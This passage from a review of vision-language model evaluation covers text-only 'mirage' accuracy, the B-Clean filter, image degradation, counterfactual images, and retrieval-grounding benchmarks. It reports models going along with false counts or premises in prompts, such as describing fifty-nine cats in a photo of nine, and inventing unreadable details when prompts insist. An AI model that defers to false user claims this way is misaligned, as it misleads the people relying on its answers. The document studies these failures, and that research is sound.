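| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 | 64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 | 31 |
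| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 | 35 |

Two of Gemini 3 Pro's mirage scores are below 50%, which contradicts the statement that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them. The counts may come from a different run. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest accuracy with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. If high scores came mainly from clues in the text, the model that does best with images should also do well without them.

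Even after the correction, models keep a quarter to nearly two thirds of their above-chance accuracy without images. That is a lot for benchmarks meant to test vision, but some of it is legitimate, since a medical question may describe symptoms and history that would help a doctor rule out options before looking at the scan. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid. The effect also varies greatly between benchmarks, as Ahmed and colleagues' results on scanned documents show.

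### A text-only model that beat radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues removed the images from 100,000 questions in its public training set and used the remaining text to train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a text-only model. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the answers before this training.

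On test questions it hadn't trained on, the model beat every leading vision-language model in the comparison. It also beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

The comparison with radiologists is weak evidence about medical skill, because the text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions and answers from the same source. It could learn which options tend to be correct for a given wording. The radiologists didn't have that training and had to rely on the X-rays. The leading vision-language models presumably lacked it too, so the experiment doesn't show that they use the same patterns.

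Accuracy on a benchmark can't prove that a model used the images. A model with no access to them got the best score, and its explanations didn't reveal that it hadn't seen them. A fluent description of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the model examined it.

### Guessing and mirage mode

Benchmark builders often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this "guess mode" with "mirage mode", in which the model receives the ordinary question without the image or any warning that it is missing. In guess mode, they also asked the model to give a reason for its guess.

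GPT-5.1 was less accurate in guess mode than in mirage mode on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, its accuracy was higher in mirage mode for 23, higher in guess mode for 5, and tied for 2. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the model were equally accurate in both modes.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model operates in two modes. In guess mode it reasons cautiously from the visible text, while in mirage mode it behaves as though it had an image and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark. Consistent with this account, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM without images when the prompt named the benchmark, perhaps because the name helped it recall something about the questions.

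The result could have simpler explanations. The guess prompt also asked for a written reason, so the prompts differed in more than whether the model was told that the image was missing. Telling a model to guess might also make it reason less thoroughly. The comparison covers only one model, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference that needs direct tests of the model's internal workings.

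Whatever the mechanism, asking a model to guess can underestimate how many questions it would answer correctly without the image. For example, MMMU-Pro was filtered to remove questions that text-only models could solve, but the three models in the table still answered 45% to 50% of it correctly without images.

### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean for comparing models on an existing benchmark. It has four steps:

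1. Run each of the models on the whole benchmark without images, and record which questions it answers correctly.
2. Remove every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional step, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any further questions that it can answer.
4. Run the models with images on the questions that remain.

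They applied the filter, without the optional step, to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75.3% in MMMU-Pro. The table shows each model's accuracy with images before and after filtering, in percent.

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
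| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

These results don't show that about three quarters of the questions need no image, or that the scores on the right measure the models' true visual ability.

The filter would remove a large share of the questions through lucky guesses alone. If three models guess randomly and independently among five options, the chance that all of them miss is $0.8^3$, or 51%, so the filter would remove 49% of the questions even if the text gave no help. With four options, it would remove 58%.

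The models did better than chance, so some of the removed questions must contain useful clues. But the three models didn't mostly succeed on the same MicroVQA questions, which they should have done if those clues worked for every model. Given their individual accuracies, 21% of the questions would have remained if the models' successes were unrelated, and 23% did. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks, where 26% remained instead of an expected 18%, and 25% instead of 15%. Asking each question several times with the options in a different order would help separate lucky guesses from answers based on real clues.

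The low scores after filtering partly result from how the filter selects questions. It keeps only questions that all three models got wrong from the text alone. If a question's wording suggests a wrong option and the image doesn't settle the answer, a model will probably choose that option again. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Questions with mistakes in the answer key are also likely to remain, because a good model will usually be marked wrong on them with or without the image.

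On MicroVQA, the filter removed most of the questions on which images had helped Gemini 3 Pro. Without images, the model missed 707 of the 1,042 questions. The filter removed 467 of these because GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered them correctly without an image. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score implies that it got at least about 70% of those 467 right with the images, compared with only 23% of the 240 that the filter kept.

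Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are not absolute measures and can't be compared with the scores of models that weren't part of the filtering. They recommend the method only for ranking the models that were included. They report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks, and both times the only change was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. The two models were about 5 questions apart out of 428 on the filtered MMMU-Pro, and about 10 out of 514 on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM. Differences that small could easily be noise, so even the rankings may be unreliable.

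### Weakening the image

Removing an image completely shows whether a model needs one, but not how much of the detail matters. In May 2026, Lan and colleagues studied the effect of detail by degrading images in stages and testing seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Lan and colleagues started by deleting visual tokens at random before they reached the language model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B, deleting 75% of the tokens lowered accuracy on POPE by only about 3%. Two larger models did slightly better with 25% of their tokens deleted than with all of them. Lan and colleagues point out that the remaining tokens may still carry much of the deleted tokens' information, because the vision encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture. The results therefore don't establish that the models barely use the image.

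They therefore damaged the photographs themselves, by blacking out part of each one or mixing in random noise. The table shows accuracy on POPE, in percent, for five of the models.

| Model | Normal | No image | 75% black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 50 | 81 | 60 |
| InternVL3-8B | 98 | 50 | 80 | 71 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 | 57 | 80 | 54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 | 50 | 76 | 72 |
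| Molmo-7B-D | 95 | 51 | 77 | 75 |

Lan and colleagues consider these declines small for such severe damage, but they look larger as error rates. Covering three quarters of the picture raised Qwen3-VL-32B's error rate nearly fivefold, from 4% to 19%. A person who saw only the remaining quarter would also do better than chance, since a strip of road makes a car likely.

In the column without images, most models fell to 50%, which is chance on POPE's yes-or-no questions. They can therefore infer almost nothing from the wording of the questions, and their accuracy on damaged pictures must come from what is still visible, including the general scene.

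To test whether models' answers depend on the object being visible, the researchers took pictures that contained the object and blacked out either its exact pixels or a rectangle covering it. Qwen3-VL-32B answered that the object was present in 96% of the original pictures, 90% of those with its pixels blacked out, and 74% of those with the rectangle. For Molmo-7B-D, the figures were 94%, 67% and 46%.

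A "yes" can be reasonable here, because blacking out a bench leaves a bench-shaped hole, which is good evidence that one was there. The rectangle also hides the outline, and all seven models said "yes" less often with it. The models erred more clearly when the researchers used Gemini 3 to replace the object with something unrelated. The correct answer was then "no", but the six models tested still said "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures.

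Accuracy can stay the same while a model becomes much less certain. Lan and colleagues measured this with the decision margin,

$$\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers "yes". Suppose that covering a bench lowers the probability of "yes" from 99% to 60%, and that these are the only two answers. The margin falls from 4.6 to 0.4, but the answer is still "yes", so accuracy doesn't change. This is roughly what happened in the experiment. Hiding the object reduced the margins, but they mostly remained positive, whereas without any image the models had little preference either way.

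The question format explains only part of this stability. Lan and colleagues also tested free-form descriptions on another benchmark, AMBER. Models mentioned more absent objects and fewer present ones when the images were damaged, but the changes were limited unless the image was missing entirely.

Lan and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the vision encoder. In its deeper layers, the vectors for different regions of a picture became more alike, which could make it harder for the language model to check a particular spot. This explanation fits the results, but they present it only as a possibility. Testing it would require changing the encoder and seeing whether the models then responded more strongly when an object was hidden.

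The last test let the models answer "unknown" as well as "yes" or "no". When the picture was 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "unknown" to 81% of the questions and Gemma-3-12B to 78%, while most of the other models rarely or never did. These two models could recognise that a picture was too noisy to use, but when there was no image at all, they chose "unknown" 0% of the time and still answered "yes" or "no".

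## Experiments that set the image against expectation or prompt

Experiments in which the image conflicts with the model's expectations, or with text from the user or a retrieved page, can show which source the model follows. Deleting or damaging the image doesn't show this. Ordinary photographs don't either, because a model that relies on a rule of thumb is usually right about them.

Suppose a model counts correctly on a fraction $v$ of cat photographs and answers "four" on the rest. Its accuracy on ordinary cats is

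$$v + (1 - v) = 1,$$

whatever $v$ is. On three-legged cats its accuracy is $v$. Researchers therefore create a conflict by altering the picture or by putting something false in the prompt. They also record which wrong answer the model gives, since "four" suggests the rule and "two" suggests a miscount.

A wrong answer still has several possible causes. The model may have failed to detect that a leg was missing (weak perception), given its expectation more weight than what it detected (a strong prior), or agreed with a false statement from the user (deference).

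### Extra legs and altered logos

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on 1,392 images covering seven topics. They used image-generation software to add a leg to 91 animals, producing five-legged pumas and three-legged chickens, and to alter logos, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Other images showed flags with an extra star, chess positions with a missing piece, game boards with an extra row, optical illusions changed so that the well-known answer was wrong, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so any expectation could come only from the picture and the model's stored knowledge.

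Five leading models of early 2025 correctly answered every question about the unaltered versions of the images. On the altered test images, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the usual version, such as three stripes for the Adidas logo. The table gives percentages for three of these models and two others.

| Model | Animal legs | Logos | Chess pieces | All seven topics | Usual answer |
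|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 13.9 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 16.0 | 76.8 |
| o4-mini | 0.2 | 9.3 | 44.1 | 20.3 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 84.7 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | 33.3 | 46.8 |

The average of 17% overstates the five models' accuracy, because the illusion questions have yes-or-no answers and guessing gets half of them right. Without the illusions, the average is 11%. GPT-5 improved greatly on chess pieces but hardly on legs. All these scores date from 2025.

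*FREAK* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of details with 1,799 questions. To make the pictures, the team's software first generated a realistic, ordinary picture and then edited one detail, for example swapping the red and green lights on a traffic light. Generating the odd picture directly works less well, because image generators tend to produce the normal version. Many of the questions are multiple choice, with four options: the correct answer, the common-sense answer, another wrong answer and "The correct answer is not listed".

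Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the models, at 45.5%, and gave the common-sense answer 40.3% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 29.9%. A hundred undergraduates, who knew the pictures might be counter-intuitive, averaged 86.7%. Yin and colleagues also tested four open models with the original pictures on a subset of the questions. InternVL3-38B scored 93.6% with the original pictures and 44.0% with the edited ones, so the questions weren't too hard for it.

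### Whether the models saw the change

The extra legs are visible enough for a small model to count. Moondream-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model trained to count, answered 74.4% of the leg questions correctly. This doesn't show that the larger models perceived the extra legs, because their vision encoders and training are different.

Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals using the internal vectors of a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The classifier was 95% accurate with the vision encoder's output and 89% accurate with the language model's last layer. The full model nearly always answered "four", so its accuracy was 50%, the same as chance. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detects.

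This is good evidence that the information can reach the end of the network without affecting the answer, but there are two reasons for caution. If only the five-legged pictures were edited, the classifier may have detected traces of editing instead of legs. The model also has trouble using visual information even when it has no strong expectation to override. It was right 66% of the time when distinguishing four plain rectangles from five, while a classifier using its last layer was right every time.

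Removing the background raised the five leading models' average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. Recognising the scene had evidently encouraged the usual answers. But only about half of the answers that changed became correct, and the rest became other wrong answers.

In another test, the models received labelled examples of a four-legged and a five-legged animal, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. With this help, o4-mini gave the animal's usual number of legs in 13% of its answers, down from 97%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%, which suggests weak perception. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8%, either because it relied less on its prior expectation or because it copied "five" from the example. Copying could have scored about 75%, since 68 of the 91 animals were five-legged mammals.

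The evidence from FREAK supports the view that the model's prior expectations cause these errors. When Yin and colleagues replaced an ordinary picture with its edited version, the probability of the correct option rose more than that of the other options, even when the model still answered wrongly. In those cases, the edit affected the model's output, but too weakly to change the answer.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy on FREAK in ten of eleven models, though some declines were small. Yin and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct option as the reasoning progressed in three model families. In over 70% of failures, the model favoured a wrong option from the start and kept it. In most of the others, it first favoured the correct option, then wrote something false about the image and switched to a wrong one. Weak perception can't easily explain those reversals, because the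 image stayed the same throughout.

### Edits that leave the picture plausible

In *VFaith*, Yu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried to edit images in ways that change the correct answer without making the picture absurd. They took about 660 questions from two existing benchmarks, identified the visual cue that each answer depended on, and had an image editor change it so that another of the original options became correct. In one example, the editor changes a label on a geological diagram from "Earthquakes within the crust" to "Earthquakes within the lithosphere". People checked the results. The edits vary in plausibility, though, and another example puts the Statue of Liberty on the mountain above Rio de Janeiro.

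The declines were much smaller than in FREAK. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 82.8%, GPT-4o's from 81.5% to 75.6%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 75.6% to 72.9%. InternVL3-78B had the largest decline, from 78.3% to 60.4%. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the smaller declines suggest that models lose far less accuracy when a changed detail doesn't contradict a familiar fact.

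Yu and colleagues also found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro answered a question correctly before the edit and incorrectly afterwards, it repeated its original answer 86% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. The repetition could come from memorised benchmark answers, from an expectation based on the rest of the picture, or from overlooking the edit.

A separate set of 91 perception questions were directly about the edited details. The best model, Seed1.5-VL, got about half of them right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right. These scores could mean that models often overlook the edits, but that is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 83% on the main questions, most of which also depend on an edited detail. The perception questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to seeing the edit, such as having several similar descriptions to choose from.

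### Prompts that overstate a count

A prompt can contradict a picture that has not been altered. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) first asked three 7-billion-parameter models how many objects were in each photograph. When a model counted correctly, they asked it to describe one to five more objects than the photograph showed, as in "Describe the 4 waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three.

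When the image showed two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false one in roughly 20% to 40% of cases, mostly when it was one too high. With more than four objects, they accepted the false number up to 80% to 90% of the time, and how far it exceeded the true number no longer mattered much. One model described fifty-nine cats in a photograph that showed nine.

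Weak perception seems to contribute even though the models could count these objects. When asked directly, they gave the true number a high probability for up to four objects and a lower probability for more. Rudman and colleagues found that a model was more likely to accept the false number for photographs where it had been less confident in its count. The correlation was moderate for Janus-Pro (0.46) and Qwen2-VL (0.37) but only 0.10 for LLaVA-OneVision, even though that model showed the same overall pattern. Lower confidence is therefore only part of the explanation. A cleaner test would keep the number of objects fixed and blur the picture in stages.

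Rudman and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible. An attention head is a small component that moves information between tokens, for example from a number in the prompt to the answer. They disabled heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, which removes anything specific to the current prompt. They ranked the heads by how often this restored the true count, then disabled the top three in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in each of the other models. The table shows the results as percentages of responses, alongside those from disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

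| Model | False number, all heads on | False number, random heads off | False number, top heads off | True number, all heads on | True number, top heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6 | 37.8 | 1.4 | 45.7 | 77.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5 | 54.6 | 3.2 | 37.7 | 70.7 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1 | 58.3 | 10.2 | 30.5 | 70.9 |

The models still counted about as well as before when asked directly, and their scores on POPE barely changed. They also became less likely to accept false colours in prompts such as "Describe the purple banana", although the researchers had chosen the heads using only counts. The share of responses that went along with the false colour fell from 99% to 5% for LLaVA-OneVision, but only from 85% to 45% for Janus-Pro.

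So the information needed for a correct answer was usually available, but copying from the prompt displaced it. This looks more like repetition of text than deference to the user. Many of the influential heads are in the first layers of the language model, before it has done much to combine the prompt with the image. Janus-Pro also copied the prompt's format. Before the heads were disabled, it wrote the number as a digit in 44% of its responses, and nearly all of those responses were wrong. With the heads disabled, it used a digit in 3%.

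### False premises and insistent prompts

In the counting experiment, the prompt gave the wrong count for objects that were in the picture. A question can also presuppose an object that isn't there, as some of the misleading questions in KnowHal do. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) built HalluScope to measure how much the presupposition itself matters. It is unrelated to Jin and colleagues' benchmark of the same name.

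Each picture comes with four questions. For a baseball scene, the model has to say whether there is a bat (yes), a statue (no) and a baseball cap (no, though one would be expected). The last question is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", and the correct response is that there is no cap. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Expected absent object | False premise |
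|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

Khayatan and colleagues take the high scores in the first two columns as evidence that perception is good enough and that most errors come from expectation and wording. But a bat is likely in a baseball scene and a statue is unlikely, so a model with poor vision could answer both questions correctly from expectation. The errors about the cap could therefore come from weak perception, with the model relying on expectation when it can't see the image well enough.

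The last two columns are better evidence, because both concern the same absent object in the same picture. When the question assumed the cap was there, Qwen2-VL's score fell by 27 points and LLaVA's by 53. The change from a yes-or-no question to an open one may explain some of the drop, but weak perception can explain little of it. A newer Qwen3-VL model of similar size did better, rejecting 81.6% of the false premises.

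Khayatan and colleagues also trained models on pairs of answers to prefer the one that fitted the image. This raised Qwen2-VL's score on false premises from 58.0% to 82.8%. On a different benchmark, however, its score on questions with true premises fell from 88.0% to 69.6%, because the model had partly learned to dispute what users told it, whether or not they were right.

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) varied how insistent the prompt was. The researchers generated 800 pictures in which the requested information was missing, such as badges with illegible names, clocks with no readable time, and a speaker without a microphone. They paired each picture with five prompts. For a badge, the mildest was "Is the name clearly visible in this image?" and the strongest was an order to provide the name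 "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Among nine small open models, DeepSeek-VL-7B's rate of unsupported answers rose from 38.6% with the mildest prompt to 63.8% with the strongest, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 21.4% to 37.6%. InternVL2.5-8B's rate stayed at about 14% throughout. Gemma-4-E4B's rate rose from 1.5% to 13.5% at the middle prompt strength, then fell to 0.1% at the strongest. In one example, a model's answer for an unreadable clock was about 10:10, with a comment that watch advertisements often use this time. Its answer changed to 9:07 when the prompt became more forceful.

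The picture stays the same across the five prompts, so any change in the answers comes from the wording, which differs in more than tone. The mildest badge and clock prompts ask whether something is visible, while the others ask the model to transcribe it. For missing objects, the two strongest prompts tell the model to answer "present" when it is uncertain. A model that does so may be following the instruction correctly, so not all of the rise should count as hallucination.

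### When trusting the expectation makes sense

Five-legged dogs are very rare outside these benchmarks, and a model whose vision is imperfect is often right to distrust it. Suppose that one dog photograph in 10,000 shows five legs, and that a model perceives five legs in 99% of those photographs and in 1% of photographs of four-legged dogs. When it perceives five legs, the probability that the dog really has five is

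$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.99}{0.0001 \times 0.99 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.01.$$

The model would be right 99% of the time if it ignored what it perceived and answered "four". On this view, tests that use only altered pictures penalise a sensible policy, and the small declines in VFaith are a better guide to ordinary use.

The weakness of this defence is that the figure of one in 10,000 describes dog photographs in general, while people rarely ask how many legs a dog has unless something looks odd. Likewise, they rarely ask about a part or a logo unless it looks damaged or suspicious. If one in ten of the photographs that come with the question shows a five-legged dog, the same calculation gives a probability of 92%, and the model should rely on what it perceives.

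A model should also rely less on prior knowledge when the user warns that the usual answer may be wrong. Vo and colleagues told models not to assume anything from prior knowledge and to answer only from what was visible, but average accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. Either the instruction did too little to reduce the models' reliance on prior knowledge, or their visual perception was too poor for it to help.

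Accepting false statements in prompts needs a separate defence, because user mistakes are far more common than dogs with extra legs. Someone who mentions four waterlilies has probably looked at the picture, so their number is some evidence, and a model unsure whether there are three or four could reasonably accept it. That can't justify describing fifty-nine cats in a photograph of nine when the model had already counted them correctly.

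## Tests of systems that consult retrieved sources

A system that searches before it answers can fail in more ways than a model given only an image. It can identify the wrong object, find the wrong page, misread the right page, or ignore what it found and answer from memory. Scoring only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these failures, so some researchers check each claim against the retrieved material, and others examine the whole search. These checks reveal more about where a system failed, but they rely on judge models for harder decisions, such as whether a model actually used an image.

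### Marking the answer

*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, contains 6,462 single questions and 1,956 longer conversations of the kind that someone wearing smart glasses might have. Most of the photographs come from such glasses, and some are deliberately dark, blurred, rotated or partly blocked. About 89% of the material needs facts that aren't in the image, such as whether a dryer would work in Europe.

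A fully correct answer scores +1, a response such as "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong or irrelevant answer scores −1. The average is the truthfulness score. On the single questions, a GPT-5 system with web search was right 62.7% of the time, wrong 30.5% of the time, and gave no answer to the other 6.8%:

$$0.627 \times 1 + 0.068 \times 0 + 0.305 \times (-1) \approx 0.32.$$

An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so guessing scores higher than declining only if $p$ is above one half. This scoring is stricter than plain accuracy. But like FACTS Multimodal, it measures whether answers are factually correct, not whether the image or retrieved sources support them, and Wang and colleagues call every wrong answer a hallucination.

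Two systems can also have nearly the same truthfulness and behave very differently. GPT-5 mini with a simple search set-up scored 31.5%, almost the same as the GPT-5 system, but it gave fewer right answers (48.7%) and fewer wrong ones (17.2%). The winner of a contest based on the benchmark declined 61.2% of the questions and was wrong on 9.6%, for a truthfulness of 19.7%. These systems had different search tools, and the contest used different test questions, so small differences between their scores mean little. Someone who would act on a wrong answer needs to know the error rate as well as the truthfulness.

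### Where the support is lost

To answer a question about an object in a photograph, a system has to identify the object and then find the relevant fact. CRAG-MM provides a search tool for each step. Its image search covers 93% of the objects in the questions, but searching with the whole photograph finds the right object for only 52%. Cropping the photograph by hand raises this to 58%. The web search returns the needed fact in its top 50 results for an estimated 89% of the questions.

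If a system relied entirely on these tools and their failures were independent, it would have support for both links on about 46% of the questions ($0.52 \times 0.89$). A system could exceed this figure because a model can recognise many objects by itself. The two rates suggest that identification is the weaker of the two links. Consistent with this, the industry systems did much worse when they had to recognise something by its appearance than when there was text to help.

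Wang and colleagues also compared three models with and without retrieval. The table gives percentages for the single questions.

| Model and tools | Correct | No answer | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no retrieval | 37.4 | 43.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, image search | 39.3 | 43.9 | 16.8 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 mini, image and web search | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no retrieval | 36.6 | 38.0 | 25.4 | 11.2 |
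| Gemini 2.5 Flash, image search | 37.9 | 36.8 | 25.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, image and web search | 49.9 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, no retrieval | 28.2 | 39.1 | 32.8 | −4.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, image search | 13.5 | 71.0 | 15.6 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 90B, image and web search | 30.1 | 50.1 | 19.8 | 10.3 |

Image search alone helped very little, and it halved Llama's correct answers because the model declined to answer far more often. One possible reason is that the search index contains about 20 irrelevant entries, many of them lookalikes, for every relevant one. Adding web search gave every model more correct answers, but also slightly more wrong ones than image search alone.

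Retrieval made GPT-5 mini's answers more reliable. Of the questions it attempted, the share it answered incorrectly fell from 34% without retrieval to 26% with both tools.

Retrieval can fail to help when a question needs several sources. In *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions combine facts from multiple articles and images, every multimodal retrieval system tested did worse than GPT-4o answering without retrieval. The systems often retrieved only some of the images they needed and had trouble combining those they retrieved.

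FACTS Search, a text-only benchmark from Cheng and colleagues, gives all models the same search engine. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of its questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 73.2%. Claude declined to answer more often, but the answers it gave were correct slightly more often than Gemini's (88.2% against 87.6%). The benchmark excludes questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, but other models may still be able to answer some of the rest that way. A judge marks only the final answer, so the score doesn't show whether the answer came from the search.

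### Marking each claim

Ji (2025), in *MRAG-Suite*, describes a program that checks long answers against the retrieved material. It first splits an answer into atomic claims. A judge model then compares each claim with up to three retrieved images and three text passages, one at a time, and decides whether the item entails the claim, contradicts it or is neutral. Finally, the program gives each claim a single label:

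1. If any item entails the claim, the label is "entailment".
2. If none does but at least one contradicts it, the label is "contradiction".
3. Otherwise, the label is "neutral".

Suppose an answer has ten claims, of which six are supported, three are neutral and one is contradicted. The two main scores are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{entailed}}{\text{all}} = \frac{6}{10} = 60\%, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{neutral}}{\text{all}} = \frac{3}{10} = 30\%.$$

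Neither numerator includes the contradicted claim. An answer with six supported claims and four contradicted ones would have a hallucination rate of zero, even though it is worse than the first answer. Faithfulness is the safer score because subtracting it from 100% gives the full share of unsupported claims, which is 40% for both answers.

The labelling rule can also hide a conflict between an image and a text. If a retrieved page describes the Tyne Bridge as red and a retrieved photograph shows it is green, the claim "the bridge is red" still counts as entailed, because one supporting item is enough.

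Checking one item at a time causes the opposite error when a claim needs two items to support it. The claim "The bridge in this photograph opened in 1928" needs both a photograph that identifies the bridge and a page that gives the date. Each is neutral by itself, so the program would wrongly count the claim as a hallucination.

Ji's published results can't all come from these formulas. For Claude 3.5 on a set of questions about photographs, faithfulness is 39.5% and the hallucination rate is 85.1%, which add up to about 125%, an impossible total for shares of the same claims. The method is a useful illustration of claim checking, but the results are poor evidence of how often models hallucinate.

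FACTS Grounding v2, also from Cheng and colleagues, is a text-only counterpart. A model receives a document of up to about 32,000 tokens and must write a long answer using only that document. The answer fails if it contains even one ungrounded claim or is too vague to be useful. The first condition makes long answers more likely to fail. If each claim were supported 97% of the time, independently of the others, 74% of ten-claim answers would meet it, but only 40% of thirty-claim answers would.

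Scores on FACTS Grounding differ greatly from those on FACTS Search. OpenAI's o3 got 74.8% on Search but only 36.2% on Grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 63.9% and 74.2%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a model that is good at finding correct answers evidently doesn't always keep to a source. The two models that judge Grounding answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also weak at identifying ungrounded ones. On 320 answers that people had marked, their F1 scores for this task were 46 and 50 out of 100, respectively.

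### Checking information and citations separately

A claim can be true and well supported by the retrieved material but have the wrong citation. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses separate F1 scores for information and citations. In both, precision covers the claims in the answer, and recall covers a reference list of claims that a good answer should contain.

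For InfoF1, precision is the share of the answer's claims that the evidence supports, and recall is the share of reference claims that the answer includes. For CiteF1, precision is the share of the answer's claims that their own citations support, and recall is the share of reference claims that appear in a sentence citing a source that supports them.

Suppose an answer makes four claims. The evidence as a whole supports three of them, but the cited pages support only two. The reference list has five claims. The answer includes two of these, one of them with a suitable citation. Then

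$$\text{InfoF1} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.4}{0.75 + 0.4} \approx 0.52, \qquad \text{CiteF1} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.29.$$

The difference tells a developer that the answer contains better information than its citations suggest.

Martin and colleagues compared such scores with human judgements using Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two methods rank the same things. Tau is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.66 means the methods agree on 83% of pairs and disagree on 17%.

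In a test with articles written from videos, people checked the claims themselves. Their checks against a reference article correlated with ratings of overall quality (tau of 0.66), but their checks against the videos did so much less (tau of 0.12). Readers' ratings are thus a poor guide to whether an answer is grounded, even though readers had to rate factuality too. The test was small, with three versions of one system and ten topics.

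The automatic versions worked well on text reports, with a tau of 0.78 for coverage of information and 0.79 for support by citations. On the video articles, the automatic precision score for information had a tau of 0.73 with people's checks against the videos, while older methods had tau values close to zero or negative. The citation version had a tau of only 0.27. On another set of video articles, the automatic scores hardly agreed with people's quality ratings, and the average tau for recall was −0.20.

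The model that checks claims against a video is a weak point. The best one tested was right 70% of the time when it had to use both picture and sound. The model also checks one video at a time, so, like the program in MRAG-Suite, it can miss a claim that follows only from two sources together.

### Marking the whole search

In *Silent Failures in Multimodal Agentic Search*, Wu, Gao and Yang (2026) looked for problems that a correct answer can hide. They examined each search trajectory, the full record of a model's reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The table lists their six types of failure, with made-up examples based on a photograph of the Tyne Bridge and the question "When was it built?"

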